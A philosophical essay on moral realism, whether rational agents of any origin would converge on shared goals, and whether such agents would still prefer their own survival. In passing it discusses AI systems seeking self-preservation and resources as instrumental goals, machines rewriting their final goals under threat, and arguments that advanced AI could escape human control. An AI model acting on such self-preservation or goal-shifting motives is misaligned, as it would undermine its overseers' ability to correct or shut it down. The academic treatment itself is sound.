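# Objective values, convergence among rational agents, and self-preservation

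## The argument from objective values to shared goals, and its terms

Metaethics studies what moral claims are about and whether any of them are true. The philosophy of personal identity studies what makes someone the same person over time and why that matters. One argument about rational agents draws on both. If some things are worth pursuing regardless of what anyone wants, then perhaps every rational agent would come to pursue them, whatever its origin. And if all rational agents pursued the same things, perhaps none would have a reason to want to outlive the others.

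Suppose two minds share a failing outpost on a distant moon. One evolved, and it inherited its fear of death from ancestors that fled predators and guarded their young. Engineers built the other to run the outpost. The remaining power can keep only one of them going, and the survivor will direct the settlement of the surrounding planets for thousands of years. Someone asks each of them whether it matters which one survives.

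Whether an evolved alien or a built mind survives seems to matter a great deal, because the two presumably want different things. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) would expect an evolved alien to care about food, injury and offspring, and perhaps its reputation. A built mind need not care about any of these; its one basic goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. A future controlled by such a machine would contain little that the alien wants. But suppose both minds have reflected for a very long time, have found the same things worth bringing about (less pain, for instance), and now want nothing else. Then each gets everything it wants if the other survives, and it is hard to see what reason either could still give for being the one to survive.

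### The five premises

The reasoning behind that thought has five premises, with a conclusion along the way.

1. Existence: there are objective values.
2. Knowledge: rational agents in ideal conditions would come to know them.
3. Motivation: whoever knows them pursues them.
4. Common aims: they give every agent the same aim.

So rational agents of any origin, in ideal conditions, converge in their goals.

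5. Replaceability: an agent whose goals another would pursue equally well has no reason to prefer its own continuation to the other's.

So no such agent has reason to prefer its own survival to that of another who would do the same work.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, groups claims similar to the first three premises under the name "the Moral Realism Tall Order". He distinguishes the claims from one another because a true morality would not by itself change what an agent does. The agent must also be able to discover that morality, and the discovery must compel it to act. Häggström is sceptical of the package but does not give it zero probability.

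The pairing of Knowledge with Motivation is ancient. J. L. Mackie, who denies in *Inventing Right and Wrong* that there are objective values, finds it in Plato's theory of Forms. In that theory, the Good exists eternally outside any mind, and being acquainted with it is enough to make people act on it, whatever they were inclined to do before. Plato therefore thought philosopher-kings could safely hold unchecked power.

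Common aims does not follow from the values being objective, though it is easy to overlook because it may seem to. A value could be objective and still be agent-relative, giving each agent an aim that refers to that agent, such as that I be free of pain. Two agents who both recognised such a value would have different aims, which might conflict. The argument works only if the values are agent-neutral, such as that there be less pain, whoever feels it.

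The replaceability premise depends on why agents want to survive. Bostrom points out that an agent with a goal for the future will usually do more for that goal if it survives to work on it, which gives it a reason to survive. If another agent would do the work equally well, that reason does not favour one agent's survival over the other's. Two workers may still achieve more than one, so the premise does not make an agent indifferent to dying and applies only when choosing which of the two survives. The premise also assumes that the agent has no separate attachment to itself. Human beings seem to have such an attachment, called self-concern, which is caring about what happens to someone because that someone is oneself. A being that wants to live for the sake of living loses something when another takes its place. The earlier premises are supposed to exclude this kind of attachment, because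 an agent whose goals have all become the shared ones no longer has a special wish for its own survival.

An agent and its exact copy are the limiting case of shared goals. They are qualitatively identical, meaning exactly alike, but numerically distinct, meaning there are two of them. The copy starts with whatever goals the original had, even counting sand, so their goals match without any discovery about value. Replaceability can therefore apply to copies even if every earlier premise is false. Goals that can only be stated with the word "I" complicate this. If the original and the copy each want "that I survive", they want different things, because each wants its own survival.

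A second route to shared goals replaces Knowledge and Motivation with the claim that rationality itself supplies the desires. A fully rational agent already wants certain things, without first having to learn what is valuable and then respond to it. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, traces the idea to Immanuel Kant and names Christine Korsgaard as perhaps its best defender. On their view, an agent that seeks a consistent policy for acting in the world becomes ethical by doing so. Petersen also reports Allan Gibbard's objection that a Caligula who wants to produce as much suffering in the world as he can could still be thoroughly coherent. This route still needs something like Common aims, because rationality might give each agent a desire for its own good and leave the agents as divided as before.

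Someone who takes objective value seriously enough may put it above the survival of a species. In *Could Anything Be Right?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls that in 1999 he thought morality might require the extermination of humanity. If it did, he "saw no virtue in taking a stand against morality". He later decided that he had been massively mistaken about what morality is.

### Objective values and final goals

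An objective value is something worth pursuing regardless of what anyone wants or believes. Thomas Nagel gives an example in *The Limits of Objectivity*, from The Tanner Lectures on Human Values. Two people are in hospital with severe burns. One of them understands why his own pain gives him a reason to want a painkiller, and why his neighbour's pain gives the neighbour one, but asks how the neighbour's pain could give *him* a reason to want anything. Nagel thinks the question is crazy, because the neighbour's pain is just as awful as the man's own, and its awfulness gives him a reason to want it relieved. If Nagel is right, the relief of pain has objective value, and a patient who does not care about his neighbour's pain is missing a reason to care.

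Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true and that their truth does not depend on anyone's attitudes. A realist can allow that many values concern feelings. There would be no pain to relieve without creatures that suffer, but "pain is bad" could still be true whatever anyone thought of it. Mackie had argued that objective values would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe. Nagel answers that the badness of pain is just the fact that anyone able to view the world objectively has reason to want the pain to stop, so the realist does not have to add any strange objects or properties to the universe.

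The existence of objective values is not enough by itself to predict what agents will do. Mackie compares a world that has objective values with one that has none. People might value and condemn things in the same way in both, although in the first world something "backs up and validates" some of their concern. Any prediction about aliens or machines therefore has to come from the premises about knowledge and motivation, or from the second route.

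An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. The standard example in this literature is a machine whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It may mine ore, but only to make paperclips, and it would stop if it could make them from seawater instead. Survival can be either kind of goal. For most people it seems to be both, but a designer could build an agent that valued survival only for the work it made possible.

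Final goals are harder to tell apart from instrumental ones when goals change. Petersen uses the example of Ebenezer Scrooge, who comes to prefer company to money. Scrooge may have acquired a new final goal, or he may have wanted happiness all along and found a better way to get it. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors raised a similar case with Häggström, asking why a paperclip machine could not work out that preserving ecosystems is a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström replied that a machine that did so had never really had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal must have been more like "make paperclips until something worthier turns up". He concedes that this reply is partly circular, because it assumes that fixed final goals like making paperclips are possible, which a believer in the first three premises would dispute.

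### Convergence of belief, of goals and of conduct

Convergence of belief occurs when agents who start with different views about what is valuable come to hold the same ones. An alien and a machine might both conclude that pain is bad without either doing anything about it. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Forethought's essay on whether future people will aim at what is good, gives the example of people who come to believe they ought to give money to charity but still don't.

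Goals converge when agents who start with different goals come to want the same final outcomes. Two castaways who each want the only place in a lifeboat can describe their goals in the same words, but they want incompatible outcomes. Agents can also share a goal without sharing any belief about value. For example, engineers could build a machine that works to reduce pain but has no belief about whether pain is bad.

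Häggström, following a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, pictures an agent's changing final goal as a path through the space of all possible goals and asks where such paths can end. If the Tall Order holds, there is a single resting point, the goal that true morality prescribes, and every sufficiently intelligent agent reaches it. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so nearly every point is a possible resting point. There could also be a handful of resting points, with an agent's origin determining which one it reaches, or none, in which case goals would keep changing forever. Even a true morality might leave some ties for agents to break as they like, which would also create several resting points.

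Convergence of conduct is a weaker thing. Agents act alike, or at least fit in with one another, while wanting different outcomes, and there are several ways for that to come about:

- Different goals can call for the same means. Bostrom argues that agents with a wide range of final goals would all seek resources and better technology, and would usually try to stay in existence. The sand-counter and the paperclip machine would behave much alike for a time, and for that very reason they could come to blows over the same iron.
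- Pressure can bring people into line. Forethought recalls that the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, after intense pressure from the US federal government. Most Mormons now disapprove of it, so belief sometimes follows conduct.
- Parties can strike a bargain. In another of Forethought's examples, people with ordinary moral views take the Milky Way, and a smaller group who want the greatest total happiness take every other galaxy within reach. Each side gets nearly everything it wants without persuading the other of anything.

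An agent is replaceable by another only if their goals converge. If the machine at the outpost has been helpful only because it needed the alien's cooperation, the alien would be foolish to leave the future to it.

The argument does not need the shared goals to be good, because agents who shared a mistaken goal would be just as replaceable. Forethought asks about "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence", and includes "accurate" because agents could all settle on the same mistake. Accuracy matters earlier in the argument, where it is supposed to explain why minds that started with nothing in common would come to share goals. Forethought suggests that readers who find moral realism confused can treat the issue as a prediction. The question is then whether humans, aliens and AIs would all reach the same ethical views in the right conditions, or whether only beings that started out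 similar would.

### Two senses of "rational"

"Rational" can mean good at reaching one's goals. Bostrom uses "intelligence" in roughly this sense, to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. "Rational" can also mean responsive to all the reasons there are, including reasons to have some goals and not others.

Bostrom uses an example from Derek Parfit to distinguish intelligence from rationality. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he doesn't care about any that fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs, and he may plan his painful Tuesdays with great skill. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that and asks readers to grant only that the man need not be unintelligent. David Hume gives a more extreme example of someone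 who prefers the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. Nagel agrees with Hume that such a person need not contradict himself or expect anything false, but still calls him unreasonable, "to put it mildly".

If "rational" means good at reaching one's goals, the argument looks absurd. Häggström imagines a machine whose only goal is to win at the board game Go, and which learns that killing all humans would reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering in the world. The machine could accept this as a fact without caring about it, since its skill at getting what it wants gives it no evident reason to want something else.

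Suppose "rational" means responsive to all the reasons there are. If objective values exist and give everyone reasons, a rational agent will then respond to those reasons, so Knowledge and Motivation are true almost by definition. But this definition does not show that the alien or the machine is rational in this sense, or could become so. It also does not support Existence or Common aims, because an agent that responds to every reason might find that there are none, or that its reasons all concern itself.

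An argument that switches between the two senses of "rational" can take a claim that is obvious in one sense and apply it to agents that are rational only in the other. Häggström reports that Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a similar charge against an opposing argument, the usual case for fearing advanced AI. They object that it relies on a broad notion of intelligence for the prediction that machines will escape human control, and on a narrow one for the claim that machines could have any goal. Häggström replies that the narrow notion is enough for both steps.

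The phrase "ideal conditions" might legitimately connect the two senses. It means full relevant information, no errors of reasoning and as much reflection as needed. It should not include getting the right answer about value, because that would make the Knowledge premise true by stipulation. The argument therefore has to start with agents that are merely good at reaching their goals, such as the sand-counter. The first three premises together imply that if the sand-counter had every fact, reasoned without error and reflected for a million years, it would stop counting sand, unless counting sand turned out to be what is worth doing.

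## Whether moral realism requires that rational agents agree

Suppose the sand-counter reflected faultlessly for its million years and still sincerely believed that nothing was more worth doing than counting sand. Some people might conclude that there are no objective values, because a mind in ideal conditions would have found them, while others might conclude that such values exist and the sand-counter missed them. The choice between these conclusions depends on whether moral realism implies that rational agents would come to agree. Conversely, if minds from unconnected worlds came to agree about value, many people would take it as a sign that they had discovered something.

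### Why realism seems to require agreement

In *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, Hassan (2019) uses "Convergence Thesis" for the claim that moral realism is false if there are fundamental moral disagreements. A disagreement is fundamental if it would persist even among people who were rational, open to new evidence and fully informed about the non-moral facts. Hassan lists thirteen philosophers, both realists and anti-realists, who have argued for the thesis. Its supporters need not require agreement about everything. Realism could still be true if the only remaining disagreement were over whether to give 20% or 30% of one's salary to charity.

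Mackie used the thesis that moral realism requires rational agents to agree as an argument against objective values. As Lillehammer (2004) reconstructs the argument in *Moral Error Theory*, lasting disagreement is compatible with objective truth only if it comes from some fault, such as bad reasoning or ignorance of the evidence. Mackie thought that much moral disagreement does not come from such faults, and concluded that we have reason not to believe in objective moral truth. Lillehammer finds the argument respectable. He points to disputes among people who seem perfectly reasonable, over the status of human and animal life and over the territorial claims of different ethnic groups. He also notes that the demand for agreement is compatible with much variety. Everyone could agree that tax evasion is wrong for the well fed and permissible for the starving. A true judgement might also leave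 two options tied, as in "You should move to Malaga or Madrid". Mackie's argument requires disagreements that cannot be resolved in either of these ways.

Michael Smith, who defends moral realism in *The Moral Problem* (1994), accepts the same thesis but is more hopeful that rational agents would agree. His account of reasons requires the desires of fully rational creatures to converge, and he thinks we can be fairly confident that they would. Sobel (1999) argues in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that Smith justifies neither this requirement nor his confidence that it would be met.

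Derek Parfit gives the most careful version in *On What Matters*, where he defends what he calls the Convergence Claim. This is the claim that people would have similar normative beliefs (beliefs about what anyone has reason to want or do) if they all knew the relevant non-normative facts, used the same normative concepts, understood and carefully reflected on the relevant arguments, and were free of any distorting influence. Parfit thought that if people would still disagree deeply in those conditions, he could not reasonably suppose that he and his allies had an ability to recognise normative truths that everyone else lacked. He also thought that if nobody had that ability, nobody could reasonably believe that there were any such truths. A review of *On What Matters, Volume III* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that Parfit found it deeply unsettling to disagree with philosophers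 such as Bernard Williams and Sharon Street.

Mackie takes disagreement as evidence that there are no objective values. Parfit's reasoning implies instead that if the Convergence Claim failed, we would lose our grounds for believing in objective values, and that could happen even if they existed. Of the five premises, the failure would threaten Knowledge directly and Existence only indirectly.

### Realism without a promise of agreement

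In *Moral Realism without Convergence* (2010), Sarah McGrath argues that we have no reason to think realists must expect rational and informed people to agree about morality. On her view, the only claims about convergence that realists must accept are trivial.

A claim that people would converge on a moral question can become trivial if the ideal conditions include having only true moral beliefs. Davis, in *An Alternative to Relativism*, asks whether thoughtful people would ever all agree about eating animals that are killed instantly and painlessly. Suppose two people who disagree about this know everything about what animals feel and what farms do, make no mistakes in logic, and overlook no evidence. It is hard to say whether they would agree, and a prediction that they would could turn out false. Now suppose also that each has only true moral beliefs. If there is a truth about the matter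 and each has a belief about it, they must agree. But two people with only true beliefs about whether the number of grains of sand on Boracay is odd would also agree. The added condition guarantees agreement without explaining how anyone would get from a false belief to a true one. For a similar reason, Davis refuses to count the truth of the disputed belief as relevant information, since counting it would rule out lasting disagreement by definition.

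The extra condition is harder to spot in a phrase like Parfit's "distorting influence" than when someone states it openly. If only things like self-interest or wounded pride count as distorting, the Convergence Claim is a real prediction. But the claim is guaranteed to be true if the phrase covers anything that leads a person away from the normative truth. The sand-counter's love of counting sand would then count as distorting simply because it led to the wrong answer.

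Realism on its own does not seem to support the stronger prediction. Realists hold that moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes, which, if anything, seems to make it less likely that attitudes will match those truths. Two reasoners can start from different moral convictions, weigh the same facts and make no logical errors. Even if one of them is right, it does not follow that the other's convictions will eventually prove self-defeating. Lillehammer thinks convergence is fundamental to some moral thought, but lists mind-independent realism as an obvious exception.

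David Enoch comes to a similar conclusion by going through the arguments from disagreement one at a time. In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* (2008) he defends what he calls Robust Realism, the view that there are perfectly objective moral truths that do not reduce to natural facts. The crudest argument against it is that the ancient Greeks thought slavery permissible and we think it wrong, so there is no truth about slavery. That does not follow, because the Greeks may have been mistaken. One could add the premise that neither side was mistaken, but only someone who already rejects realism would accept it.

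A better argument starts from the premise that objective moral truths would have to be self-evident, so that anyone who understood them would accept them. It concludes that there are no such truths, because the Greeks understood the question and got it wrong. Enoch thinks realists can and should deny that moral truths are self-evident, though he admits that they then need some other account of how people come to know them.

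In the version philosophers take most seriously, people disagree about morality across and within cultures, and the best explanation may be that their opinions reflect their ways of life rather than an independent moral reality. Realists offer other explanations, including poor reasoning, stubbornness and ignorance of non-moral facts. Enoch concludes that disagreement itself has "almost no weight" against realism. He thinks some of the arguments pose a serious challenge, but that disagreement plays only a minor part in them.

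Enoch also points out that realism requires only that *some* moral truths be objective. Other values may hold only within a culture. So even if every rational agent found the objective truths, these might be few, and the agents could still disagree about everything else.

All of this supports moral realism but weakens the argument for shared goals. If McGrath is right, Existence can be true while Knowledge is false. Objective values could exist, and the alien and the machine at the outpost could reason perfectly, yet never agree on what those values are.

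### Making agreement part of the definition

Another way to deal with the problem is to define moral realism by convergence. On this definition, realism is true if people who wanted to do the most good, and who had unlimited time, excellent advice and every means of testing themselves for bias, would all come to largely the same conclusions. The argument for this definition is that a moral truth every ideal reasoner would miss seems unintelligible, because it is unclear what would make it true or why anyone should care about it.

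The realist can reply that truths nobody can discover are common. Either it rained where Athens now stands on a particular day ten million years ago or it did not, and if no trace remains, no amount of reflection will tell us which. The defender of the definition may answer that we know what rain is, so we know what it would have been for rain to fall there. It is much less clear what an undiscoverable wrong would consist in. But the realist can point to Nagel's burned patient, who has a reason to care about his neighbour's pain but does not see that he has one.

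The definition makes sense for someone who mainly wants to know which kinds of realism would change what we ought to do. But it has the odd result that if ideal reasoners agreed only because they had all started with the same tastes, their agreement would still count as realism.

Realists who do without convergence face a further difficulty about language. Suppose translators render one of the alien's words as "good", but the alien applies it, even after ideal reflection, to quite different things from those that humans call good. The word may not mean "good" at all. In that case the alien and the humans are not disagreeing, because they are talking about different properties. *Normative realism* examines whether realists can explain how speakers who disagree so deeply still refer to the same thing, without assuming that they would agree in the end. Parfit's Convergence Claim avoids the problem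 by requiring that everyone use the same normative concepts, but it therefore predicts nothing about an alien who lacks those concepts.

### From agreement to realism

Smith also argues in the opposite direction. People once disagreed about slavery, workers' rights and women's rights as stubbornly as they now disagree about other things, and moral argument helped many of them reach agreement. Smith infers that fully rational people would probably also resolve today's disagreements. He adds that the best explanation of the trend is that people have been converging on moral truths, which were far from obvious. Michael Huemer makes a similar case from the spread of liberal attitudes to war, torture, slavery and democracy over many centuries. He says that people abolished slavery "because slavery was unjust".

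This argument is modeled on natural science, where physicists who start out disagreeing tend to agree later, apparently because there are facts for them to find. Bernard Williams doubted that ethics works the same way. He allowed that human beings might well come to share an ethical outlook, but he thought it would be wrong to explain their agreement by how things actually are.

Hassan gives reasons for that doubt. He grants, for the sake of argument, that moral views have become more alike, and asks what else could have caused it. Audiences give way to skilled speakers with bad arguments, and to attractive people. In one experiment, young Chinese men were more likely to accept an unfair offer when an attractive woman made it. In another, by Sherif in 1936, people in a dark room watched a spot of light that only seemed to move. At first they reported very different movements, but their reports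 became more alike when they had to give them in front of a group. Conquest can have a similar effect on a larger scale, when an occupied people loses the means of keeping its own moral views alive. Hassan calls such causes arational because they do not work by giving anyone a good reason.

These examples show that we cannot tell from agreement alone what caused it, though they do not show that slavery ended because abolitionists were attractive. Anyone arguing from agreement to realism therefore needs a history of how people came to agree. Sherif's experiment is a particular problem for the comparison with physics, because its subjects converged on an estimate of how far a stationary light had moved.

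Agreement between minds that had never met would be stronger evidence, because neither could have influenced the other's values through flattery or conquest. Similar evolutionary pressures might still have given them similar values.

Agreement about what to do can also leave open whether moral realism is true. Parfit argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories agree about which acts are wrong. Baumann compares this to a problem in the philosophy of science: incompatible theories may fit exactly the same evidence. Philosophers have traditionally used that problem to argue against scientific realism, and Baumann suggests reading Parfit's result as a similar argument against moral realism.

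### Agreement without realism

Someone who rejects moral realism can still expect minds to converge. The "convergent morality thesis" is the claim that more than a tiny fraction of possible minds would want roughly the same things after ideal reflection, and that these are roughly the things we would end up thinking good. One can accept this prediction whether or not one believes that anything makes the shared conclusion true.

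One advocate of the thesis puts its probability at about 75%, but warns that this number is not robust. The main evidence is that people seem to make progress when they reflect on morality. They arrive at moral views by arguments that would have persuaded their former selves, and it seems sensible to move towards the views of those who have thought longer and know more. A sceptic can reply that people start with many shared assumptions, and that some of the change in their views may be conformity. None of this evidence comes from minds very unlike ours.

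A society that values paperclips above everything and one that values staples above everything would probably both prohibit stealing, because a society without theft produces more of either. But each would ultimately justify the rule by its own goal. If morality is like this, reflection might lead agents to the same rules without bringing their final goals any closer together.

Assuming human morality has outgrown its origins in producing more humans, the same advocate gives a 40% chance that each person would end up somewhere significantly different, 15% that many humans would agree with one another but not with other kinds of mind, and 45% that human reflection would lead to something more universal, which some aliens would reach too. Only the last possibility directly supports the thesis. The 75% therefore seems to rely heavily on minds that would not agree through reflection alone reaching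 a shared aim by bargaining. Critics of the thesis object that people bargain when they have not converged.

Bargaining can even lead an agent to change its final goals, however. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe machines that do this to win allies. An agent normally has reason to protect its goals, since a machine that wants paperclips will judge any new goal by how many paperclips it would produce. But if other agents can see at least part of what the machine wants, and would treat it better if it wanted something else, changing its goals may be the best way to get more paperclips.

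For example, a paperclip machine and a thumbtack machine form an alliance and make it binding by rewriting their goals to value both products equally. Then a powerful third machine, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They calculate that, under their mixed goals, the extra thumbtacks are worth the loss of every paperclip. They therefore adopt the third machine's goals, and the former paperclip machine now wants a universe without paperclips.

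All three machines end up with the same final goal, which goes beyond an ordinary compromise. But their convergence began as an agreement about conduct. Each machine worked out only what the others would do to it, and discovered nothing about the worth of thumbtacks. If the third machine had loved paperclips and hated thumbtacks, the same reasoning could have led all of them to the opposite goal.

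Miller and colleagues think that very fierce competition could push surviving machines towards almost identical goals, suited to influencing one another and continuing to exist. That would be a strange basis for treating the machines as replaceable. If each machine has come to want, in part, that *it* survive, their goals match only in wording, as the castaways' did.

### What different views predict

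In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, Wei Dai describes six positions with different implications for where reflection would lead. He does not consider bargains, including "acausal" ones, in which agents who cannot communicate cooperate by predicting each other's choices.

| Position | Dai's label | What to expect of agents with different origins |
|---|---|---|
| There are facts about what everyone should want, and advanced species tend to discover them | Realist and internalist | Most want similar things, with occasional exceptions such as paperclip machines |
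| There are such facts, but the part of a mind that finds them motivating is not fully in control | Realist and externalist | They share moral values and also keep some of their own |
| There are no such facts, but there are facts about how to turn emotions, drives and vague intuitions into preferences | Relativist | They may use the same correct method and get different results |
| There are no facts of either kind, but each individual's reflection converges | Subjectivist | Each settles on its own values |
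| Reflection diverges even for one individual | Moral anti-realist | Where each ends up may depend on whether it had coffee first |
| There are no facts even about what is rational | Normative anti-realist | Nothing definite, since no standard settles what ideal reflection would be |

The second label is questionable, because a view on which part of the mind finds moral facts motivating looks like a weak form of internalism. The table also omits McGrath's possibility that objective values exist but ideal reasoners may fail to find them. Dai reserves "moral facts" for facts that most intelligent beings can discover and be at least somewhat moved by, so both of his realist positions already include much of Knowledge and Motivation. If we found that most advanced species wanted similar things, that alone would not show that the first row was correct, because evolution might have produced the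 same pattern without moral facts.

Some researchers would rather not assume convergence. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome...*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) identify an "Axiom of Rational Convergence" behind much work on making AI systems act well. This is the assumption that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias would converge on a single correct set of beliefs, values or plans. The paper compares it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Replacing Euclid's axiom gives a different but equally consistent geometry, and dropping the convergence axiom can similarly still leave a workable approach to ethics and AI safety.

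Leibo and colleagues don't assume that rational agents would come to agree about morality. People disagree about whether fairness means equal shares, shares according to need, rewards for effort or respect for rank, and many such disagreements seem to persist despite more education, information and time to think. Societies still hold together through courts, customs and negotiation. Leibo and colleagues therefore treat disagreement as permanent and ask how people who disagree can live together.

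That seems a sensible policy for building machines that must serve people who disagree now, but it is weaker as evidence about ideal agents, because even very well-educated people fall far short of full information and unlimited reflection. The paper treats whether human conversation tends towards truth as an empirical question. A realist could join the paper in rejecting convergence without accepting its further claim that what we ordinarily call facts depend on norms that vary between cultures. McGrath could give up the axiom and keep objective values, but she could not then tell the alien that the machine would find them if it thought for long enough.

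## Whether agents with different origins would reach the same moral beliefs

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin imagined people raised under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees. He had little doubt that the unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty" to kill their brothers, as worker bees do, that mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and that nobody would interfere. He thought such creatures would still have a conscience, but it would trouble them about different things from ours.

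Suppose the young of some species were once born in burrows that could feed only one adult, and for millions of years only those that killed their siblings left descendants. Members of the species now have plenty of food, along with science and moral philosophy, but they still feel bound to kill their siblings and ashamed if they put it off. They know exactly how much the siblings suffer. If killing them is objectively wrong, the Knowledge premise implies that these creatures would find that out, given enough time and no mistakes in reasoning.

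### Street's dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that moral realists cannot explain how evolved creatures would come to know moral truths. Her first premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Across cultures, people think they have reason to stay alive, to help their own children before strangers and to return favours. Almost nobody thinks that kindness deserves punishment. People probably do not inherit these judgements, so selection shaped them indirectly, by acting on older, unreflective tendencies like the pull a bird may feel to feed its chicks. If we had evolved like lions, whose males often kill cubs that other males have fathered, our considered moral views would probably have been different. Street admits that this evolutionary account is partly speculative, and her argument assumes that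 it is roughly right.

The realist has to say how natural selection is related to the moral truth. If they are unrelated, letting selection shape our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by luck. Because there are so many possible sets of values, most of our moral beliefs would probably be false.

The natural reply is that people can change their values by reflecting on them, and have changed them a great deal. Street agrees, but denies that reflection gives us an independent check. We test a moral judgement by asking whether it fits our other moral judgements and the non-moral facts. If selection has distorted our moral judgements as a whole, we are only testing some distorted judgements against others.

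A sibling-killer who feels pity for her brother, for example, has to decide whether the pity or the duty to kill him is the mistake. She can judge only by her other convictions, many of which developed around that duty. She might conclude that pity is a childish weakness, much as many humans have concluded that favouring their own group is a prejudice. Someone who started with stronger pity could reason just as well and conclude that the duty is the mistake, unless the two shared a deeper principle that settled the matter.

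Pain looks like the best candidate for a starting point that every species shares. Street asks what the realist means by "pain". If the word covers only sensations that a creature is already inclined to avoid, then the badness of pain seems to depend on that inclination. If it also covers sensations that a creature might enjoy, then a patient on a suitable drug could enjoy his pain, and it is hard to insist that he still has a reason to stop it. Even if the realist can answer this, Street's argument concerns only whether pain is bad for the one who feels it. The sibling-killers could agree that each of them has reason to avoid her own pain without seeing that as a reason to spare anyone else.

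Suppose instead that selection is related to the moral truth, because ancestors who could recognise moral truths did better. Parfit suggested something similar when he said that selection favoured our ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured speed in cheetahs. Street treats this "tracking account" as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a rival is better. On the rival view, moral judgements spread because they made creatures act in useful ways, whether or not the judgements were true. For example, parents who thought they should care for their children did care for them, and so left more descendants.

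The rival explanation is simpler because it does not mention moral truths. It is also clearer. Noticing a fire helps a creature avoid being burned, but moral facts cannot physically injure anyone, so it is unclear how noticing them would have helped. The rival explanation also explains why people have tendencies they later reject, such as hostility to outsiders, and why nobody thinks that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it.

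*Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) defends the tracking account by arguing that the three main objections to it are flawed. But the sibling-killers make it harder to use the account to support Knowledge. If selection led our ancestors towards the truth about siblings, it led the sibling-killers' ancestors away from it because their food supply was different. The sibling-killers still feel the duty when there is plenty to eat, and a realist would not explain this by saying that killing a sibling really was permissible when only one could live.

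Another possibility is that moral knowledge is a by-product of general intelligence, as our knowledge of astrophysics is. This would suit Knowledge best, because any sufficiently intelligent mind could then acquire moral knowledge, whether it evolved or was built. Street answers that grasping moral truths would take a specialised ability, which is no more likely than the human eye to arise by accident. That answer may be too hasty if ordinary reasoning is enough to grasp them. But astronomers reason from observations of the sky, and the sibling-killers, who have observed their siblings' deaths in detail, cannot learn from those observations whether the deaths matter. They also need a moral premise, and general intelligence does not obviously supply one.

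### The normative lottery

In a later paper, Street (2016) compares the realist to someone who insists that she has won the lottery when all she knows is that she entered it. Each ticket is a possible value system, and *Striking coincidences* (Hopster 2019) quotes some of the alternatives to ours, including systems that put counting grass or clasping hands above everything else. If only one system is true and causes beyond our control could have given us any of them, ours is almost certainly false. The argument no longer depends on natural selection. Upbringing or an engineer can also give a mind its values, so the argument applies to a built mind like the sand-counter too.

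A realist can reply that lottery tickets have equal chances because the draw is random, but no random draw determined the moral truth. It can be reasonable to think that pain is far more likely to be bad than good without first working out how we came to think so. This position is consistent, but it would not show the sibling-killer that she was wrong, because she considers her own system very likely to be true for reasons that look equally good to her.

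Hopster thinks the force of the lottery depends on which value systems count as real possibilities, and discusses several attempts to reduce the number:

- William FitzPatrick argues that some of the systems are unintelligible. We cannot understand what it would be for clasping one's hands to matter more than saving a drowning child. This may eliminate the hand-claspers, but the sibling-killers' duty is all too intelligible, since it has to do with family and survival.
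- Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau hold that basic moral truths are true by virtue of our concepts, "for beings like us in worlds like our own". Anyone who denies them is then confused or is not using moral concepts. If the sibling-killers have moral concepts, reflection should clear up their confusion. But they may not be enough like us for the claim to cover them.
- Micah Lott ties the truth about how to live to the characteristics of a species. Reflection would then lead humans to the truth about human life and the sibling-killers to the truth about theirs, which might include the killing.

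Hopster objects that realists who narrow the range of coherent moral beliefs must also explain why ours fall within it. For example, even if it is incoherent to approve of killing siblings, realists must still explain how we came to have coherent moral beliefs.

Realists can also admit that they were lucky. Someone who narrowly escaped growing up in a cult was lucky, but she can still know that the cult's doctrines are false. Luck would be a problem if our moral beliefs were lucky guesses, but it is less of a problem if we were lucky to get minds that are reliable about morality. This is a reasonable defence of human moral knowledge, but it implies that the sibling-killers were unlucky. They could reflect perfectly and never find the truth, which makes Knowledge false. Calling such minds less than fully rational would make Knowledge true only by definition.

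### Explaining the match by a third factor

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, agrees that realists must explain why our moral beliefs match the moral truths. His explanation is that both are connected to survival. Survival is at least somewhat good, and selection favoured creatures whose beliefs led them to promote it. These creatures therefore tended to believe, correctly, that what promoted survival was good, although the moral truth did not cause these beliefs. Enoch calls this a pre-established harmony, as when two clocks agree because someone set them both correctly.

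Other philosophers use wellbeing or pleasure in place of survival, and Erik Wielenberg uses mental capacities. He argues that if moral rights exist, any creature with certain mental capacities has them. A creature needs those same capacities to believe that it has rights, so if it believes this, its belief is true.

These explanations all assume a moral claim, such as that survival is good, which is the kind of belief Street asked realists to defend. She calls this assumption "trivially question-begging". Parfit answers that her demand is impossible to meet. If a despot ordered someone to show that a clock was right without assuming anything about the time, the person's failure would not show that the clock was wrong. Similarly, we defend the reliability of eyesight with evolutionary biology, and biologists rely on their eyes.

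Street replies that we have a detailed account of how our eyes detect objects, and that realists have no comparable account of how we detect moral truths. As Hopster says, without such an account the assumption that survival is good looks like something Enoch added just to get the right answer. Klenk (2017), in *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat Due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*, argues that one version of the third-factor reply works only if externalism about epistemic defeaters is true. This is roughly the view that whether something undermines a belief can depend on facts the believer can't access.

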